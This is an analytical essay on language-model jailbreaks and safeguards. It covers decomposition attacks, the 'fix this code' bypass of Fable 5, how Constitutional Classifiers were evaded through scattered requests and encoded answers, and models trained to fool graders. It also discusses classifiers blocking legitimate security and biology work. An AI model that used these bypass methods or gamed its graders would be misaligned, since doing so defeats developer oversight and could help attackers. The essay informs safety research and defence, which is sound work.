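| Improvises on fresh accounts | 1% | 20% | 20 | 63% |
| Prepares the attack offline | 50% | 20% | 1 | 83% |

Bans work well against the first attacker. The second gets around them by opening new accounts, which identity checks would prevent. Those checks do little against the third attacker, who has already made the failed attempts on a private copy of an open model. Both people and programs need many attempts to find a good jailbreak, and transfer lets an attacker make those attempts in private. This may be the strongest reason to worry about optimization even if people can write equally good prompts by hand.

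The third row depends on how well the attack transfers and how much help the attacker needs. If the prepared prompt works 5% of the time instead of 50%, the chance of success falls to 21%. At 50% per try, an attacker who needs ten answers has a 16% chance of getting them all, and one who needs 100 has almost no chance. A universal jailbreak that works on 99% of requests would still deliver all 100 answers about 82% of the time. These figures assume that the company never bans anyone for a successful jailbreak, but Redwood's monitors would check those exchanges too.

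The formula also assumes that each try has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier tries. Real attackers learn from refusals, which raises their chances, but some requests may fail no matter how often the attacker repeats them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the chance of success varied widely between requests. Suppose one request in ten has a 10% chance per try and the others have none. The average is still 1%, but an attacker with one request and 20 accounts would succeed only about 10% of the time, instead of 63%.

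### Harmful tasks made of harmless questions

Even a model that never answers a forbidden request can help with a crime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of many claims about AI, argued this in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024. A phishing email can be an ordinary message asking somebody to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They conclude that most defences belong where attackers use the output. Email scanners, for example, can block phishing whether a person or a model wrote it.

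They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the context. Like Redwood, they also think misuse is far easier to detect afterwards than to prevent inside the model, because an investigator can look at hundreds of queries from an account together.

They apply the same reasoning to biology. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary lab work, so a perfectly safe model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering. Redwood's proposal of a separate service for identified customers is a partial answer. But the case for relying on downstream defences is weakest here, because a single missed pathogen could start a pandemic, whereas email scanners can miss many messages without causing a disaster.

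An attacker can also split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, put them to a strong model and combine the answers. This requires no jailbreak, because no single question gives the model a reason to refuse. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests this method and finds that it gave attackers a modest advantage on cybersecurity questions and a larger one on biology. Monitoring is also difficult. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that a developer can't list every harmful aim in advance, and that attackers can spread their questions over time and across several tools.

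In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether a company could stop attackers who split a harmful task into questions and send them from accounts it can't connect. They built 91 hacking tasks that commercial models refused as a whole but that the protected service would complete in parts. An open model with its refusals removed split the tasks and combined the results, but couldn't complete any of the tasks alone. They also collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same 365 pieces of code used in the attacks.

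The company can stop a task by blocking one necessary piece, but if it can't tell attackers from innocent users, it has to block that piece for everyone. If there is one innocent request for each of the 365 pieces, stopping all 91 tasks means blocking 91 innocent requests, or about 25%. The defences in the experiment were allowed to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten policies stopped the attacks within those limits. When Sun and colleagues let an attacker use a standard algorithm to learn from which requests got through, the attacker's success rate rose from 47.2% to 99.4%.

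Those rates don't apply to hacking in general, because Sun and colleagues kept only the 262 of 491 screened tasks that could be split successfully. Still, the result shows a weakness that neither a more robust model nor better screening of individual requests can remove. Sun and colleagues conclude that companies need more reliable ways to link accounts, a real cost for opening new ones, or some control over how people use the answers. Identity checks therefore matter even against an attacker who never uses a jailbreak.

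### Models that judge other models

Robustness also matters when no user is malicious. Developers increasingly use one model to grade or monitor another, and if the grader has a weakness, reinforcement learning can find it. The research organization FAR.AI made this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) and warned that many plans for aligning advanced AI depend on such helper models.

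FAR.AI's main evidence that capability doesn't make an AI system robust came from the board game Go. Its researchers trained an opponent using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and the opponent beat KataGo in 97% of games. One might have expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since they are trained specifically to withstand opponents.

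Language models have since shown the same problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained only for high scores learned to fool much stronger graders, including GPT-4.1. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that models trained against graders of step-by-step reasoning reached nearly perfect scores while their accuracy stopped improving. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites earlier findings that a stock phrase, or even one punctuation mark, can make a grader give a bad answer a high score.

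Developers can limit the damage by having people check answers during training and correcting the grader. FAR.AI worries that the model may find new weaknesses faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool the people too. In 2023, FAR.AI subjectively estimated a 20% chance of solving robustness before AI transforms society and a 35% chance of never solving it. It therefore preferred to look for training methods that still work when the helper models have flaws.

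This is a good reason to study optimization against models, but a weaker reason to study gibberish suffixes in particular. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), models trained against graders of maths problems also easily learned to exploit them, and the answers that fooled the graders were ordinary wrong solutions.

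## What developers did and how their safeguards have held

In 2023, developers responded to GCG by blocking the suffixes they knew about, and they still block jailbreaks that spread online. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models for FAR.AI. They took ideas from public jailbreaks but wrote new versions, because they expected developers to have blocked the original wording.

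Developers have since put most of their effort into preventing a few catastrophic harms, above all biological weapons and cyberattacks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had jailbroken every leading model it tested. But getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. More capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak, so Davies credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

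Safeguards seem weaker against cruder attacks. In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that each chatbot produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours, either for a mass-casualty bomb or for an attack on the electrical grid with a drone or firearms.

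### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented new safeguard is a classifier, a separate model that screens conversations and blocks dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the one Anthropic built to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers designed it to stop universal jailbreaks because, like Redwood, they expect a novice making a weapon to need many detailed and reliable answers.

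The "constitution" lists allowed and forbidden topics in ordinary language. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes questions and answers on both kinds of topic. Other programs then translate and paraphrase these examples or insert them into known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognize the same content in many forms. Anthropic also uses a model to generate new attacks for the training set, and adds plenty of harmless text to keep the classifier from blocking too much.

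One classifier screens what the user sends. Another estimates, after each token the model writes, whether the full answer will be harmful, and can stop the answer midway. This one works against GCG because a suffix that makes the model comply doesn't make the harmful answer harder to recognize.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by a classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None got all ten, even at half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One person seemed to have succeeded, but a software error had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier was triggered.

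The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a lighter version to block content about chemical weapons and tested it automatically on jailbreaks it hadn't seen. The model refused 14% of the attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers increased the computation needed by 23.7% and blocked an extra 0.38% of real traffic. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a version in a challenge with eight levels. Four participants passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

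*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) explains how attackers got around the first generation of classifiers. Some scattered the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text. Others had the model answer in a code that a classifier couldn't understand from the answer alone. These attacks also made the model less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker relying on such answers would get many wrong ones, though the gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

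Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier", which judges each answer together with the question. Red-teamers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as 2.2 times fewer per query. But the counts are small. If the two designs were equally strong, the new one would still look this much better by chance about a quarter of the time. The time needed for universal jailbreaks also suggests that the new design is stronger. The four against the old design took 27 hours each on average, and the only one against the new design took 100.

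The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair. To reduce this, the final system starts with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity of the model it protects. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has already produced that activity, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a more compute-intensive check. This system uses less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute and flags 0.05% of real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that got the protected model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

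### Other layers at OpenAI and Google

Besides using classifiers, developers look for suspicious patterns in an account's history, ban misusers and restrict their most dangerous models to vetted customers, much as Redwood proposed. Google's threat intelligence team reported in November 2025 that a hacker linked to China had obtained help from Gemini by claiming to be in a hacking contest, and that Google had disabled the accounts involved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and describes safeguards adapted to each. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

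One layer of safeguards can hide a weakness in another. The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help evading screening when OpenAI switched the classifiers off. With all the safeguards on, the system refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all the requests even without classifiers. An ordinary customer couldn't have found this weakness, which supports the worry of Rando and colleagues that outsiders can't properly test layered defences.

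### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

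According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

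Researchers at Amazon soon got past Fable 5's safeguards. They gave the model code with known or planted flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues. It refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". In several more manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. This account comes from Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the firm's founder, Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist whom Anthropic had asked to read Amazon's report.

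On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the national security concern, but the company understood it to be about a jailbreak. *'Fix this code.'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had discussed the finding with the White House by phone. Kahn also explained that the finding might worry officials because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where a program is weak.

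Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The company argued that recalling models over such findings would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers.

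Moussouris went further and denied that Amazon had bypassed any safeguard. In her view, defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and no developer can remove a model's ability to do this without making it worse at defence. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts had signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls, and that Senator Mark Warner had questioned whether national security was the real motive for them.

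The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that Amazon's demonstration was harmless, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But the flaws in the demonstration were fairly simple. The government's concern would have been more reasonable if "fix this code" had also led Fable 5 to flaws that only a model of its strength could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but tests on easy flaws can't show whether it could.

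The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that government testers who examined the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extremely strong. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is little evidence of how the classifier would handle a different way of asking for the same help.

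Anthropic also proposed that companies rate jailbreaks on four points:

- how much capability the jailbreak adds to what other tools already provide
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily somebody could find or obtain it

Amazon's jailbreak would presumably score low on the first two points and high on the fourth, since anyone might ask a model to fix some code. Most optimized jailbreaks are harder to find, but a universal one would score high on the second point, and also on the first if the model were more capable than any other available.

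### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, users get a notice and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replied that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos 5. She added that attackers can use foreign and open-weight models that have no such restrictions.

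Average refusal rates don't show how often safeguards block harmless questions in specialized fields. A classifier that flags 0.05% of all traffic may still block a large share of the questions that biologists or security engineers ask, because most users never ask about either subject. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to harmless biology questions, including some close to the boundary with harmful ones. In early November 2026, the share that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, which still left more than 40% unanswered.

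### Why two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol disagree

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in one set of tests in 2026 and very well in another. Before release, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, some within hours. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which summarizes OpenAI's system card, adds that these jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them before releasing the model.

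FAR.AI ran its July test through the ordinary interface for paying developers. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-plays, false claims of authority and ways of encoding text. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Their test questions covered five kinds of threat (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), and a combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the questions about at least one of them.

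| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Hand-written prompts are enough to jailbreak a model like this. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that some of the building blocks could be found with a quick web search, and that other companies already have the defences needed to stop them.

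The zeros are harder to interpret because the automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that people had identified, and 33% of those in biology. If the biology graders missed a third of the successes for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on every biology question would score only 67% and not count as universal. The test may therefore have missed some universal jailbreaks, though that can hardly explain the large difference between Grok and Fable.

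The results of the two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible because the tests measured different things. The UK institute's experts had access that customers don't get and could develop their attacks over several rounds. FAR.AI sent prepared prompts and did not adapt them to the model's answers. It also tested the released model, after OpenAI had dealt with the attacks that the institute reported, and it tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had added its new classifier. An attacker relying on blind trial and error would probably spend at least $14,000, but a few hours of expert work could cost much less.

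More recent figures come from Gray Swan, a security company founded by three authors of the GCG paper: Matt Fredrikson, Zico Kolter and Andy Zou. Fredrikson is its chief executive, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes a new contest with $300,000 in prize money for jailbreaking AI agents. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave these chances of breaking a model's safeguards in a single attempt, as of early December 2026:

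| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If every attempt had the same chance, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of one success against GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 12 against Gemini 4 Neon. A company that monitors accounts might ban the attacker before then, and a single success is far less than a universal jailbreak. In Gray Swan's public contest in November, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An attacker who can choose between models will therefore do much better than one who needs a particular model.

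### Automated search against classifiers

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, showed in early 2026 that automated search has beaten the strongest classifiers that companies have deployed. Zou and colleagues had predicted in 2023 that attackers could optimize against filters. The paid red-teamers who attacked an intermediate version of Anthropic's new classifiers found no universal jailbreak whose results matched those of an unprotected model, but experts outside that programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

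Hand-written prompts are therefore enough for weakly protected models and for borderline requests like "fix this code". It is doubtful that they are enough for the best-protected systems, where universal jailbreaks are the main danger and people have rarely found them by hand. Timm and colleagues did not test adaptive searches, including GCG, because of the cost, but they note that these searches can work especially well where prepared prompts stop working. However, such a search usually has to query the live system many times, which gives the developer more chances to notice the attacker.
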